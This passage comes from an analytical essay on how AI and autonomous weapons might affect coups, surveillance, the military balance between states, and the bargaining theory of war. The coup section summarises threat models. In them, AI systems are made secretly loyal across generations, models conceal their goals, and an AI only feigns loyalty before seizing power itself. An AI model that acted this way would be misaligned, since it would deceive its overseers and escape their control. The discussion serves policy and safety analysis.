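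### Coups by a handful of people

Roff considers a dictator who is already in power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar ask whether a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers completely.

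The most straightforward danger of autonomous weapons is an army of machines that obey one leader. No legislature would knowingly pay for this, but it might happen through neglect. In one scenario, a government hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling what they should do when the two conflict. As commander-in-chief, the head of state has a good formal claim to their obedience, and officers may also dislike machines deciding for themselves which orders are legal. If the machines follow only the letter of the law, a leader could get them to carry out a coup by using a loophole that no human officer would take seriously.

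The loyalty could also be hidden. The head of an AI company could tell its systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could do the same to its successors, until some of them run military equipment. Researchers have already trained models that conceal their goals until they can act on them. In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought this kind of deception was still basic and easy to discover, but they worried that a company's AI might later be so far ahead that nobody outside the company could audit it properly.

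A third route is exclusive access to the strongest AI, which does not require the state to automate its army. A few executives or officials with such access could use the AI to plan, persuade, hack into other people's machines or build weapons in secret. At present, many employees at AI companies need the newest models for their work, and any of them might report a plot. Once AI can do the research itself, a company could manage without them.

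After the coup, the new ruler could use AI workers to replace strikers and, eventually, the allies who had helped him. The winning coalition would then be a single person, a case selectorate theory was not designed to cover.

Robots would not have to replace the whole army before they could be used in a coup. Davidson and colleagues point out that past coups needed very few troops, citing examples from the political scientist Erica De Bruin. Sixty soldiers overthrew President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the Ghanaian coup of 1981. About 150 overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon in February 1964 (Davidson and colleagues give the year as 1963), but French troops restored him within about two days.

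Sixty men were able to take power in Dahomey because the rest of the army let them, while 150 failed in Gabon because a stronger force stopped them. Finding enough soldiers to take part is often a minor obstacle to a coup. Plotters most need everyone else with weapons to stay out of it, which fits Singh's view that officers try to join the winning side. Established democracies rarely have coups because their soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Sixty robots loyal to the plotters would not change this unless the plotters could also stop other units from intervening.

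### Ten battalions or one program

Suppose a president wants to shut down parliament, and there are ten battalions near the capital. Each will obey him with a probability of one half, and each decides independently. If he needs at least eight of them, his chance of success is

(45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 5%.

Suppose a leader needs at least eight of ten battalions to seize power, and each battalion decides separately, with a probability of one half that it obeys him. At least eight obey in 56 of the 1,024 possible outcomes (45 + 10 + 1), so he succeeds about 5.5% of the time. If ten robot battalions instead run the same software, which obeys him with a probability of one half, all ten do the same thing and he succeeds half the time. On average five battalions obey him in both cases, so his chances rise about ninefold only because the robot battalions don't decide separately.

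Real battalions influence one another's decisions and respond to the same influences. Their officers trained together, hear the same rumours and watch one another to judge how events are likely to turn out. A model can represent this by assuming that the mood in the army favours the president half the time. Each battalion is then more likely to obey when the mood is favourable, and correspondingly less likely when it isn't.

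| How the battalions decide | At least eight of ten obey | At least three of ten obey |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, 50% each | 5% | 95% |
| Mood has some influence (70% or 30% each) | 19% | 81% |
| Mood has a strong influence (90% or 10% each) | 46% | 54% |
| All run the same software | 50% | 50% |

Shared software adds little to the president's chances if soldiers closely follow one another's lead. It lowers his chances if he needs only three battalions, because he could almost always have found three willing ones among ten that decided separately. The software helps him most when he needs nearly every battalion, as he would in a democracy where any loyal battalion might defend parliament.

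The ability to test obedience in advance may matter more than any of these figures. A president can't ask a battalion whether it would storm parliament without revealing his plan, and the soldiers might change their minds on the day. He could give a copy of the software the same order a thousand times in private. Davidson and colleagues observe that a coup would be much less risky for someone who could reliably tell which AI systems would support it. Such a president would attempt a coup only if the software obeyed in tests, and his chance of success would rise from even to nearly certain. Parliament's inspectors could run the same tests if they had access to the software and knew which orders to try.

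Crowds would also lose some of their influence. The residents of Beijing who surrounded army vehicles in May 1989 changed what the soldiers were willing to do, at least for two weeks. Designers might be able to build a robot that a crowd could persuade, but a president planning a coup would want them to leave out that ability.

### What machines don't know

Rulers also need to know who their enemies are. Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson argued in *Rage Against the Machines* (2009) that modern armies have become worse at identifying them. In their data on 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, governments won roughly four-fifths of those that began before the First World War and about two-fifths of the later ones.

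Lyall and Wilson attribute much of this decline to mechanisation. Nineteenth-century soldiers travelled on foot and bought or stole their food locally, so they had to deal with the people around them. A mechanised army brings its fuel and rations from the rear and passes through villages in armoured vehicles, so it learns less about who supports the rebels. It then punishes the wrong people, which helps the rebels recruit. In the data, more mechanised armies were more likely to lose. Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The division with far fewer armoured vehicles and more soldiers on foot learned more about its area and used force more selectively.

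A tank crew learns little about the local population because it stays inside its vehicle. Drones don't mix with residents either, but they carry cameras, and software can now go through recordings that once needed thousands of analysts. In 1989, before such software existed, East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people, one for every 180 inhabitants, and had well over 150,000 informers besides. Amodei thinks that powerful AI could read all of a country's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, even those who had never openly opposed it.

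China provides some evidence about a weaker system, digital surveillance, which made enforcers more effective but still required people to make arrests. The political scientist Xu Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they introduced it. Local governments then arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods, as one would expect if they could single out opponents and had less need to keep everyone else content. They also spent more on public security, so surveillance does not seem to have reduced the cost of repression.

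Lyall and Wilson's finding probably applies best to foreign occupations, or to rebellious provinces where people pay in cash and know who the informers are. It is less reassuring for people in a modern city who carry phones. A ruler who only wants to clear a crowd from a square doesn't need to identify anyone in it.

Administration is a harder problem for the ruler. He needs workers to collect taxes, run hospitals and keep the electricity on, and they can also refuse to cooperate. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to replace many of them. They also think a government that could raise most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to care whether its citizens prospered. If AI did the work of government and AI companies funded it, premise 4 of the argument would hold. Tax inspectors and electricians would keep whatever influence they have now if robots replaced only the police.

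### Suppliers as a new check

A ruler with obedient machines still needs someone to supply them. *War by Other Means* (Severini, 2026) argues that states are coming to depend on companies for what they used to get from their citizens. Replacing human soldiers would end draft-dodging, desertion and mutiny, but companies can also refuse. Elon Musk denied Ukraine the use of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network, in waters near Crimea. During the American war with Iran in 2026, SpaceX and the Pentagon argued over which subscription the military needed to control its drones, and each drone ended up costing twice as much.

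Severini doubts that governments can solve this by nationalising the companies. A company is valuable because it can keep inventing things, and its best engineers might leave for a rival if the state took it over. He concludes that states which want to stay powerful will have to give companies political influence, much as they once gave it to the people who filled their armies.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested how much a supplier can refuse. In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude was the only large language model authorised on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Fortune (2026). The company refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In the *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label never before applied to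 an American firm, and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the limits. Amodei called the threats contradictory because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second implied that national security depended on it.

The government carried out the first threat. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products permanently. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic sued in two courts under separate laws, and the courts disagreed.

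In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that its products were not a meaningful threat to national security and called the supply chain risk designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, but it stopped the government from punishing the company more widely for refusing its terms (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

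On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon, which had excluded Claude from its own systems and its contractors' work for it under a 2018 law on government supply chain security. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority gave weight to Claude's built-in restrictions, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

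The dispute supports Severini's view in some respects. The Pentagon could not replace Claude at once, so it wanted Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up to six months, while forbidding other contractors to use it. American forces kept using Claude during the strikes on Iran. A restriction built into a model also takes effect as soon as someone gives the order, like a soldier's refusal but unlike a workers' strike at a drone factory.

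But a supplier's refusal is a weaker check than a soldier's, because the state needs only one supplier to agree. The Pentagon also had contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI. If each of the four companies had an even chance of refusing a demand, independently of the others, the chance that all four would refuse is one in sixteen. Three refusals would have stopped the president in the example above, who needed eight battalions out of ten, but three refusals among these four companies would still leave the state with a supplier. Google's employees, for example, had very little power over the Pentagon. After they protested, Google left Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme for analysing drone video, in 2018, but Palantir took over. By Severini's account, a $70 million contract has since grown into a programme worth $1.5 billion.

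Companies could change this by refusing together, as soldiers do in a successful mutiny, but Severini notes that they have not coordinated so far. A single company with a long technical lead would have more power, but the public would then depend on its chief executive's judgement. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues that no contractor should hold "a private veto over lawful operations" and that such decisions belong to officials who answer to voters. His objection is strong while those officials obey the courts and can lose an election, but much weaker in a coup, when the people giving the orders no longer answer to courts or voters.

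Suppliers also bargain for different things than soldiers did. When conscripts won the vote, their whole class gained it. Anthropic's limits on surveillance would have benefited ordinary Americans, but the company chose those limits and could drop them. Another supplier might ask only for a better price. Companies can therefore still constrain a ruler who depends on them, but the population has little control over how they use that power.

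### Machines that fail or change sides

A ruler who relies on machines for his safety also has to worry about who else might control them. Davidson and colleagues argue that someone with much better AI than everyone else might stage a coup by hacking the army's robots, seizing some and disabling the rest. This gives a dictator already in power a reason to keep human guards. Soldiers mutiny one unit at a time and usually give some warning, but he could lose a whole robot army in an afternoon through a flaw in its shared software.

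He could protect himself by buying several systems from different suppliers, so that one flaw would not affect them all. But then, much like the ten battalions, the systems may not all obey, and he would need more engineers to maintain them. Dictators who balance one human army against another face much the same choice.

The machines might also disobey because they have goals of their own. Davidson and colleagues think a person could stage a coup with AI that only pretended to share his goals, and that the AI might then take power from him. This would be a disaster for the plotter and wouldn't protect anyone else. Refusals like those that frustrated government users of Claude do protect people, but a ruler can look for a model that doesn't refuse or pay engineers to train the refusals away. For most rulers, the practical danger is that they can't check the machines themselves and have to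 trust the few people who can. Bodyguards are also hard to check, but their commander knows roughly how a person might betray him.

### Drones in civil wars

Rebels as well as governments have armed themselves with cheap drones. In Myanmar, where the army seized power in 2021, young opponents of the junta learned to convert commercial drones to carry bombs and to 3D-print parts for them. In October 2023, an alliance of three ethnic armies attacked across northern Shan State, using large numbers of drones against the army's hilltop outposts. The alliance captured many towns and, in 2024, an army regional command headquarters at Lashio.

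The junta responded by buying many more drones from China and by conscripting young people from 2024, after losses and desertions had weakened its forces. In 2025 it recovered several towns, including Lashio, which the rebels handed back under Chinese pressure. Drones gave the rebels an advantage for a year or two, until the junta, with more money and foreign suppliers, caught up. But even with a large drone fleet and an air force, which the rebels lacked, the junta still needed conscripts.

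Ethiopia's government gained more from drones at a critical moment. In November 2021 rebels from Tigray, in the north, had advanced to within about 200 kilometres of the capital, Addis Ababa. The government had bought armed drones from abroad, including Turkish Bayraktars, which are far larger than converted hobby drones and can circle over a road for hours. It used them to attack the rebels' long supply lines, and by the end of December the rebels had retreated to Tigray. Drones were not the only cause of the retreat, because the government had also called on citizens to enlist and fought alongside regional militias and Eritrean troops. Since 2023 it has used drones against another rebellion, in the Amhara region. The strikes have killed many civilians, and the fighting was still going on two years later.

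In both countries drones helped each side kill more people, but each side still needed fighters. The rebels could compete because small drones are cheap and a volunteer can learn to fly one in a few weeks. Rebels might no longer be able to compete if the best drones came to depend on advanced AI. Amodei argues that only someone with comparably powerful AI could defend against such weapons, and an ordinary population would not have it. If the software that makes a drone autonomous spreads as easily as the drone itself, a ruler's opponents will have autonomous drones too, and he will still have to care how many people are willing to fight him.

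### Democracies that erode without soldiers

Most democracies that fail today are undermined by an elected leader rather than overthrown in a coup. The leader fills the courts with allies, takes control of broadcasters and changes the electoral rules, usually by legal means. Anna Lührmann and Staffan Lindberg (2019) found that such gradual erosion accounts for about 70% of cases of democratic decline since the early 1990s. A leader who takes this route needs votes, judges and officials much more than troops, so it isn't obvious that autonomous weapons would help him.

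Davidson and colleagues reply that AI could help a leader in other ways. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully, for example to audit every business that supports the opposition. Cheap AI workers could remove that limit. He could also replace officials who might resign or leak documents with AI. Neither requires a weapon, and both would probably become possible before a robot army did.

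Force still matters after a leader has weakened the courts and the press, because he can lose an election and may then need force to stay in power. In Poland, the governing party lost its majority in 2023 and left office. In Venezuela, the opposition published tallies showing that President Nicolás Maduro had lost the July 2024 election by a wide margin, but he stayed in power with the army's support. The outcome in each country depended partly on whether anyone was willing to use force for the loser.

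In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers into the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided hurting people. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to have members dragged out of the chamber and that he had not done so. Within about three hours, 190 members had gathered and voted to end martial law, which they could not have done if the troops had cleared the building quickly.

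## Military power without a large population

South Korea's armed forces shrank from about 560,000 troops in 2019 to 450,000 by mid-2025, mainly because so few boys were born there two decades earlier (Stars and Stripes, 2026). Governments in this position hope that machines can replace the missing recruits. If machines can do so, a small, rich or ageing state could match a much more populous enemy, and population would matter less in the balance of power between states.

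### How population enters measures of power

Researchers who study war often measure a state's power with the *Composite Index of National Capability*, or CINC. It combines total population, urban population, military personnel, military spending, energy consumption, and iron and steel production. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* gives the figures for every state from 1816 to 2022. If *x*ᵢ is a state's figure for one of the six components and *X*ᵢ is the world total, its score is the average of its six shares:

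CINC = (*x*₁/*X*₁ + *x*₂/*X*₂ + … + *x*₆/*X*₆) / 6.

Three of the index's six components count people. A country with a fifth of the world's total population, urban population and soldiers would score 10% even if it had no money, energy or steel. The index ranks the Soviet Union above the United States for most of the 1970s and 1980s, and China above the United States since the 1990s.

The political scientist Michael Beckley thinks such totals mislead, because a large population also uses up much of what it produces. In his book *Unrivaled* (2018) he subtracts a state's liabilities from its assets to find its net resources. For long historical comparisons he uses a rougher measure, which H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled* explains: GDP multiplied by GDP per head, with GDP per head standing for efficiency. If *Y* is output and *P* is population, this equals

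*Y* × *Y*/*P* = *Y*²/*P*.

When two states have the same output, the one with fewer people therefore scores higher. One of Beckley's examples is nineteenth-century China, which had a larger economy than Britain but lost wars to it. By his formula, the United States today is about ten times as powerful as China at market exchange rates, but little more than twice as powerful after adjusting for China's lower prices.

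The formula also rates Switzerland as about nine times as powerful as India, which is implausible. Beckley designed it to compare great powers, and it works badly for small states because it sets no minimum on the number of people a country needs. But a small state that hopes to replace soldiers with machines is assuming that something like this formula is true.

### The case for robot armies

The Australian defence analyst Peter Layton argued in *Our New Model Robot Armies* (2018) that a few people would control large numbers of cheap robots, each built for a particular job. An army could lose many of them without much harm and replace them faster than it could build tanks or train soldiers. Small wealthy countries might then field more combat power than much larger poor ones, and having more old people than young might no longer be a handicap.

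Layton took his numbers from an Australian general, Mick Ryan, who thought that 250 to 300 soldiers with several thousand robots could do the work of a 1,200-strong battlegroup by 2030. But Layton warned that complicated robots would need many skilled technicians. If each of Ryan's battlegroups needed 900 technicians to support it, the army would need about as many people as before.

He also expected robots to favour the defender, which matters especially to small states. A defender can place sensors along its own border years in advance, connect them over a secure network, and train its software on familiar ground. An invader has to set all this up under fire, with less data and with robots whose batteries limit their range. Layton thought borders would become strips that nobody could cross unseen, and mentioned Estonia as a small, rich country already building one. His argument is much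 stronger for a state that wants to keep its neighbours out than for one that wants to use force abroad.

### Counting soldiers and counting machines

Suppose state A has 100 million people and an output of $1 trillion, while state B has 10 million people and an output of $800 billion. Each could enlist 1% of its people or spend 2% of its output on machines. The table compares their CINC scores on the assumption that they are the only two states, do both, are equally urban, and consume energy and produce steel in proportion to their output.

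| Measure | A | B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 1 million | 100,000 | 10 |
| Spending on machines | $20 billion | $16 billion | 1.25 |
| CINC score | 73% | 27% | 2.7 |
| GDP × GDP per head | $10,000 × $1 trillion | $80,000 × $0.8 trillion | 0.16 |

B would have to enlist a tenth of its people to match A's army, but it could match A's machines by raising its spending from 2% of output to 2.5%.

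The difference is even larger if numbers matter as much as the English engineer Frederick Lanchester described during the First World War. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, an article from the US Army War College, uses his laws, among other tools, to analyse drone warfare. Under these laws, when every unit can aim at every enemy unit, a force's strength is proportional to the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number. B's soldiers would each have to be 100 times as effective as A's to make up for being outnumbered ten to one, while its machines would have to be only about 1.6 times as effective. These figures exaggerate the effect of numbers, because real battles seldom allow everyone to fire at everyone else, but a rich country can much more easily build a machine that is 60% better than train a soldier who is 100 times as effective.

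Population still affects how many machines a state can buy, because people produce the output that pays for them. A's trillion dollars comes from 100 million people who produce $10,000 each. If the same 100 million people produced $20,000 each, A could buy 2.5 times as many machines as B. A poor, populous state has more room to grow than a rich one, as China's growth since the 1980s illustrates, so B's advantage may not last.

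Layton was too optimistic about ageing, because it also affects output. If B's workforce shrank by a third and each worker produced as much as before, its output would fall to $533 billion and A's advantage in machines would rise from 1.25 to nearly 1.9. This would happen later than a shortage of recruits, since the number of 20-year-olds falls long before the workforce does. B could avoid the loss of output if machines also did much of its civilian work, but then it would need fewer of its people as workers as well as soldiers.

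Until that happens, B still depends on its people, but as workers and taxpayers instead of soldiers. The example counts against premise 4 of the argument about rulers' need for their people. A government that pays for its force with taxes still has to keep taxpayers productive and reasonably willing to pay, although their refusal takes longer to affect the fighting than a conscript's.

### States short of recruits

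South Korea has the most detailed plans for replacing recruits with machines. *병역자원 33만→12만…드론·로봇·AI로 바뀌는 전장* (송, 2026) reports that the country had 332,000 men aged 20 in 2019 and expects 120,000 in 2043. Not all of them will be fit to serve. The Defence Ministry wants conscripts to fall from 60% of active troops to 37% by 2040, with officers and sergeants making up the rest. It also wants about 30 times as many drones, but hasn't published the numbers used to calculate that increase.

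The plan for the border with North Korea replaces people most directly. The ministry wants to cut the guard force there from about 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040. AI would monitor the border for anything unusual and mobile troops would respond, so soldiers would no longer have to line the fence. The defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, told Korea JoongAng Daily that the old system had become physically impossible. The cut of 16,000 soldiers is equal to about a seventh of the decline in the size of the armed forces between 2019 and 2025.

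The total number of people would fall much less. The ministry counts about 560,000 people in defence today, including civilian staff and part-time reservists, and plans for 500,000 in 2040, a cut of 11%, while the number of drones increases thirtyfold. 송 (2026), in *드론 30배 늘리면 병력도 줄까…'소총 대신 조종기' 軍이 바뀐다*, attributes the small cut to the need for people to run and repair the drones. South Korean industry was already short of about 40,000 technical workers at the end of 2024, so the army will have to compete for people who can demand more than an ordinary conscript.

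The government also wants every soldier to learn to fly a drone, under a programme to train 500,000 "drone warriors". The Star's *Seoul to boost drone power* (2026) reports that the ministry first announced 110,000 drones by 2029, then corrected the figure to about 60,000. Jeon (2026), in *S. Korea to field 20,000 drones, train 500,000 'drone warriors'*, describes these as training drones, which would mean about one for every eight trainees. The military also intends to buy more than 20,000 cheap drones for combat. CEPA's *South Korean Drone Warriors Take Flight* points out that not all 500,000 trained soldiers will be capable operators, partly because the country lacks instructors. Jung (2026) makes a blunter criticism in the title of an essay, *South Korea's 500,000 Drone Warriors Will Be a Hollow Force*.

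South Korea's army has been shrinking, but a study for a ruling-party lawmaker, reported by The Independent, concluded that the country needs at least 500,000 troops to repel an attack by North Korea's 1.3 million. The North has the larger army, despite having about half as many people, because it puts about 5% of its population in uniform, many of them for up to ten years. The South puts under 1% in uniform. At the North's rate, it would have about 2.6 million soldiers.

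A democracy would struggle to make its young men serve for ten years, and South Korea's president wants to shorten service even as conscripts become scarce. Yi (2026), in *What Lee Jae Myung's selective enlistment plan means for Korea's shrinking military*, describes his proposal to cut ordinary conscripts' service from 18 months to 10 and hire more sergeants with technical skills. If all 120,000 men aged 20 in 2043 served, 18 months' service would provide 180,000 conscripts at any one time, while 10 months' would provide only 100,000. In Ticchi and Vindigni's account, soldiers won the vote when the state needed them, and South Korean voters may now be using the vote to shorten their service.

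Japan's armed forces rely entirely on volunteers, and in the 2023 fiscal year they recruited only about half as many as they wanted. In December 2025 the cabinet approved a record defence budget of about ¥9 trillion, including ¥100 billion for a coastal defence system of air, surface and underwater drones. The government wants the system in place by March 2028, and gives Japan's ageing and shrinking population as a reason for buying unmanned weapons. The system accounts for little more than 1% of the budget, so for now it supplements Japan's ships and aircraft rather than replacing them.

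Taiwan lengthened conscription from four months to a year in 2024, and in 2025 its defence ministry also announced plans to buy almost 50,000 drones over the following two years. China has about 60 times Taiwan's population and about 20 times its output. If military strength depended on the machines a country could afford rather than its number of soldiers, China's advantage would shrink by two-thirds but still be overwhelming. Taiwan's best hope is that an invader must cross more than 100 kilometres of open sea, where the advantages Layton attributes to defenders are greatest.

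### Who makes the machines

A state short of soldiers can buy robots only if a supplier is willing to sell them. In the mid-2020s, Chinese companies made most of the world's small commercial drones, about three-quarters of its lithium-ion batteries and around nine-tenths of the strong magnets that electric motors need. This makes China the state best placed to mass-produce a robot army, although it is one of the world's two most populous countries and has never been short of recruits.

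China has shown that it can use this position. In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which had sold drones to Taiwan's fire service. Skydio lost its main battery supplier and had to ration batteries to one per drone for several months. A small buyer would have fewer alternatives than a company in the richest country in the world. Ahn has promised to replace Chinese components with South Korean ones, according to The Standard's *South Korea says to train 500000 drone warriors to counter North Korea*, and his ministry wants standard batteries and munitions so that domestic firms can make them in quantity. These parts will probably cost more, so a given budget will buy fewer drones.

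The United States' advantage is in computing. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked was American, and about 15% was Chinese. If robots come to depend on advanced AI, a small state may have to rent it from an American company or run a free Chinese model. Either way, its army would rely on software trained in a larger country. Taiwan is an exception among small states because it makes most of the world's advanced chips, which even the United States can't easily replace.

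A long war depends more on factories than on stockpiles. In *South Korea's Drone Security* (2026), Yang Uk of the Asan Institute argues that victory increasingly goes to the side that can keep producing and using drones, whatever the quality of each one. Ukraine's government said in 2025 that the country's industry could make four million drones a year, or about 11,000 a day. At that rate, Ukraine could make the 20,000 combat drones that South Korea hopes to have by 2030 in less than two days.

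Ukraine also shows that economic output alone doesn't determine how well a country can make drones. The American economy is about 150 times as large as Ukraine's, yet Defence Matters' *Pentagon Says US Drone Industry Remains Years Behind Ukraine* reports that the Pentagon believes its own industry has to catch up. A small country can get ahead of a rich one for a time if it must innovate to survive and can test each design at the front within days.

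But Layton's argument is about small rich states, and Ukraine was not one. Russia has four or five times as many people as the territory Ukraine controls, and about eleven times Ukraine's output. If Ukraine had paid for the war alone, Russia would therefore have had a bigger advantage in a war decided by spending on machines than in one decided by numbers of men. But Ukraine's allies gave it aid worth more than a year of its pre-war output, which made up for some of its shortage of people.

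Small rich states can also be easy targets. Iran has about 90 million people, while the United Arab Emirates has about 11 million and a larger economy, so they resemble A and B. During its war with the United States in 2026, Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 1,000 ballistic missiles at the Emirates, Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait and other targets, according to Yang (2026), in *Middle East Drone War Looms on Korean Peninsula*. It sent cheap drones first to overwhelm the defences, and then missiles. An Iranian attack drone costs tens of thousands of dollars, while a Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million. A defender that needs one interceptor for each drone therefore spends about a hundred times as much as the attacker. Cheaper interceptors would narrow that gap, but at these prices a rich state can lose a contest of spending against a state with a smaller economy.

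### Large drones, small drones and the balance of power

In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) found no support for the claims that drones help weak states against strong ones, favour the attacker, or make close combat unnecessary. Many analysts had already accepted the first claim by 2021. The researchers studied Libya in 2019–20, the Syrian civil war, and the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh.

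They explain this as a contest between hiding and finding. An air defence crew must switch on its radar to find a drone, but the signal reveals the crew's position. The drone's operators likewise risk exposing the drone when they search for air defences. Winning requires money for jammers, decoys, several kinds of radar and missile, and people trained to use them together, so a weak state that buys only drones will soon lose them.

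Azerbaijan's victory over Armenia, which had seemed to be the best evidence for a drone revolution, did not depend on drones alone. Azerbaijan was richer and more populous, and Turkey supplied it with drones, jamming units and experienced personnel. Armenia, the weaker side, did not turn to drones to offset its disadvantage, and used ballistic missiles as a last resort. Infantry decided the most important battle. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days through forests and ravines to the city of Shusha and fought some 2,000 Armenian troops there at close range. Fog kept the drones from attacking Armenian armour.

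Calcara and colleagues studied only large drones, those weighing more than 600 kilograms at take-off, and said a later generation might be different. The war in Ukraine has mostly proved them right about large drones. Ukraine's Turkish Bayraktars did well in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, but became rare over the front once Russia organised its air defences. A Ukrainian pilot quoted in Lawfare gave an American Gray Eagle, another large drone, a 90% chance of being shot down.

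The small drones that came later changed the contest because their operators don't expect them to survive. Losing nine out of ten matters little if the tenth destroys a tank, and it is now mostly infantry and lorries that have to hide. Jammers and interceptors have also improved, and the Modern War Institute describes the result as a continuing competition in which neither side has a lasting lead. Calcara and colleagues' advice to be cautious about switching to small, cheap machines now looks like poor advice, but their warning that drones alone would not overcome a stronger enemy has proved more accurate. Drones have helped Ukraine stop Russian attacks with fewer soldiers, but Russia copied them within months and built a larger drone force.

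### Taking and holding ground

Small states gain least from machines when they need to take territory or govern it. A state that only wants to stop an invasion gains a great deal from drones that make ground impossible to cross. In Ukraine, drones have kept Russian troops out of places where the Ukrainians had almost no infantry. The military theorist Amos Fox, cited in the Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?*, therefore goes too far when he calls drones strategically irrelevant in long land wars because they can't take or hold ground, seal borders or protect populations.

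Taking ground is harder. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* argues that an army needs many soldiers together to seize or defend an objective, but cheap drones kill soldiers who gather. It proposes that troops disperse, come together briefly to take the objective, and disperse again. South Korea's army tried another approach at an exercise in October 2026. Drones laid smoke, unmanned vehicles searched for threats and cleared obstacles, and crewed forces followed to secure the objectives, according to The Straits Times' *Robots first, soldiers follow* (2026). The exercise showed how the army imagines a battle in 2040, which still includes soldiers. The army's chief of staff, Kim Gyu-ha, said the change would need "the understanding and support of the public".

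An occupier needs even more people, and the number depends on how many inhabitants it has to control. Military planners have often used a rule of thumb of 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants, though the evidence for any fixed ratio is weak. By that rule, A could occupy B with 200,000 people, a fifth of its army. To occupy A, B would need two million, a fifth of its own population. B's army of 100,000 would be enough only if machines did the work of the other 1.9 million, or 95% of the force.

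## Threats and wars that cost fewer lives

A government that occupied another country with machines would have few deaths of its own soldiers to explain at home. Craycraft, the US Army strategist, fears that leaders in that position would fight more readily. But their opponent would also know that they were risking fewer lives and may give way without a fight, so wars would not necessarily become more frequent.

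### Bargaining with a cheaper army

Political scientists usually approach this problem through the *bargaining theory of war*, whose best-known version James Fearon published in 1995. Fighting destroys lives and property, so both sides would be better off agreeing beforehand to roughly the settlement that a war would produce. The theory is meant to explain why they sometimes fight instead.

Suppose A and B are in dispute over something worth 100. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would cost each side 20. On average A would gain 60 − 20 = 40 by fighting, so it accepts any share above 40. B would gain 40 − 20 = 20, so it will concede up to 80. Both prefer any share for A between 40 and 80 to a war. In general, if *S* is the stake, *p* is A's chance of winning, and *a* and *b* are the costs of war to A and B, the shares that both prefer to war run from

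*pS* − *a* to *pS* + *b*.

Suppose robots cut A's cost to 5. A then demands at least 55, and the range shrinks to between 55 and 80. If the two sides always settle at the midpoint, A's share rises from 60 to 67.5, so A gains from the robots even if it never uses them. If B also bought robots and cut its cost to 5, the range would run from 55 to 65 and A's share would return to 60.

There is still room for agreement in all these cases, so the prospect of fewer deaths leads to war only in combination with some other problem. Fearon identified three such problems. The two sides may be unable to divide what they are disputing, though he thought they could usually solve this with a payment. They may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement, or they may not know how strong or determined the other side is.

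Lower losses in war can lead a state to risk fighting, most clearly when it is unsure how large its opponent's losses would be. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to suffer losses of 20 or 5 in a war. B will agree to a demand of 65 in either case, but to a demand of 80 only if its losses would be 20. If B refuses, they fight. If A's own losses would be 20, demanding 80 is worth (80 + 40) / 2 = 60 to A on average, so A demands 65 and there is no war. If A's losses would be only 5, demanding 80 is worth (80 + 55) / 2 = 67.5, so A demands 80 and accepts an even chance of war.

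Distrust can have the same effect. Suppose A's chance of winning will fall to 0.3 next year because B is building up its forces. If B's losses in a war would still be 20, B will then concede at most 50, and it can't bind itself today to give more. If A's own losses would be 20, it would gain a net 40 by fighting now, so it does better to wait. If robots cut those losses to 5, it would gain 55 and has a reason to attack now.

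### More frequent and less decisive wars

In *Blood and robots* (2019), the political scientist Erik Gartzke used this theory to predict what would happen as machines replaced soldiers in combat. He expected conflict to become more frequent but less decisive, ground forces to regain importance, and armies to be more tempted to attack civilians.

Conflict becomes more frequent because leaders who don't risk soldiers need less political support to act. They can also use force over issues that wouldn't justify many deaths. Gartzke adds that some weak opponents will concede, so some places may become peaceful while fighting starts in others.

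The American drone campaign in Pakistan fits the first part of this forecast. According to *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke 2018), the United States launched two drone strikes there in 2006 and 119 in 2010, although it was not officially at war in Pakistan. It's hard to imagine an American president sending crewed bombers into a nuclear-armed country so often, though nobody can know what would have happened without drones. Strikes fell to 48 in 2012, after civilian deaths drew growing criticism in Pakistan and the United States tightened its rules. Concerns other than deaths among its own soldiers therefore also restrained the American government.

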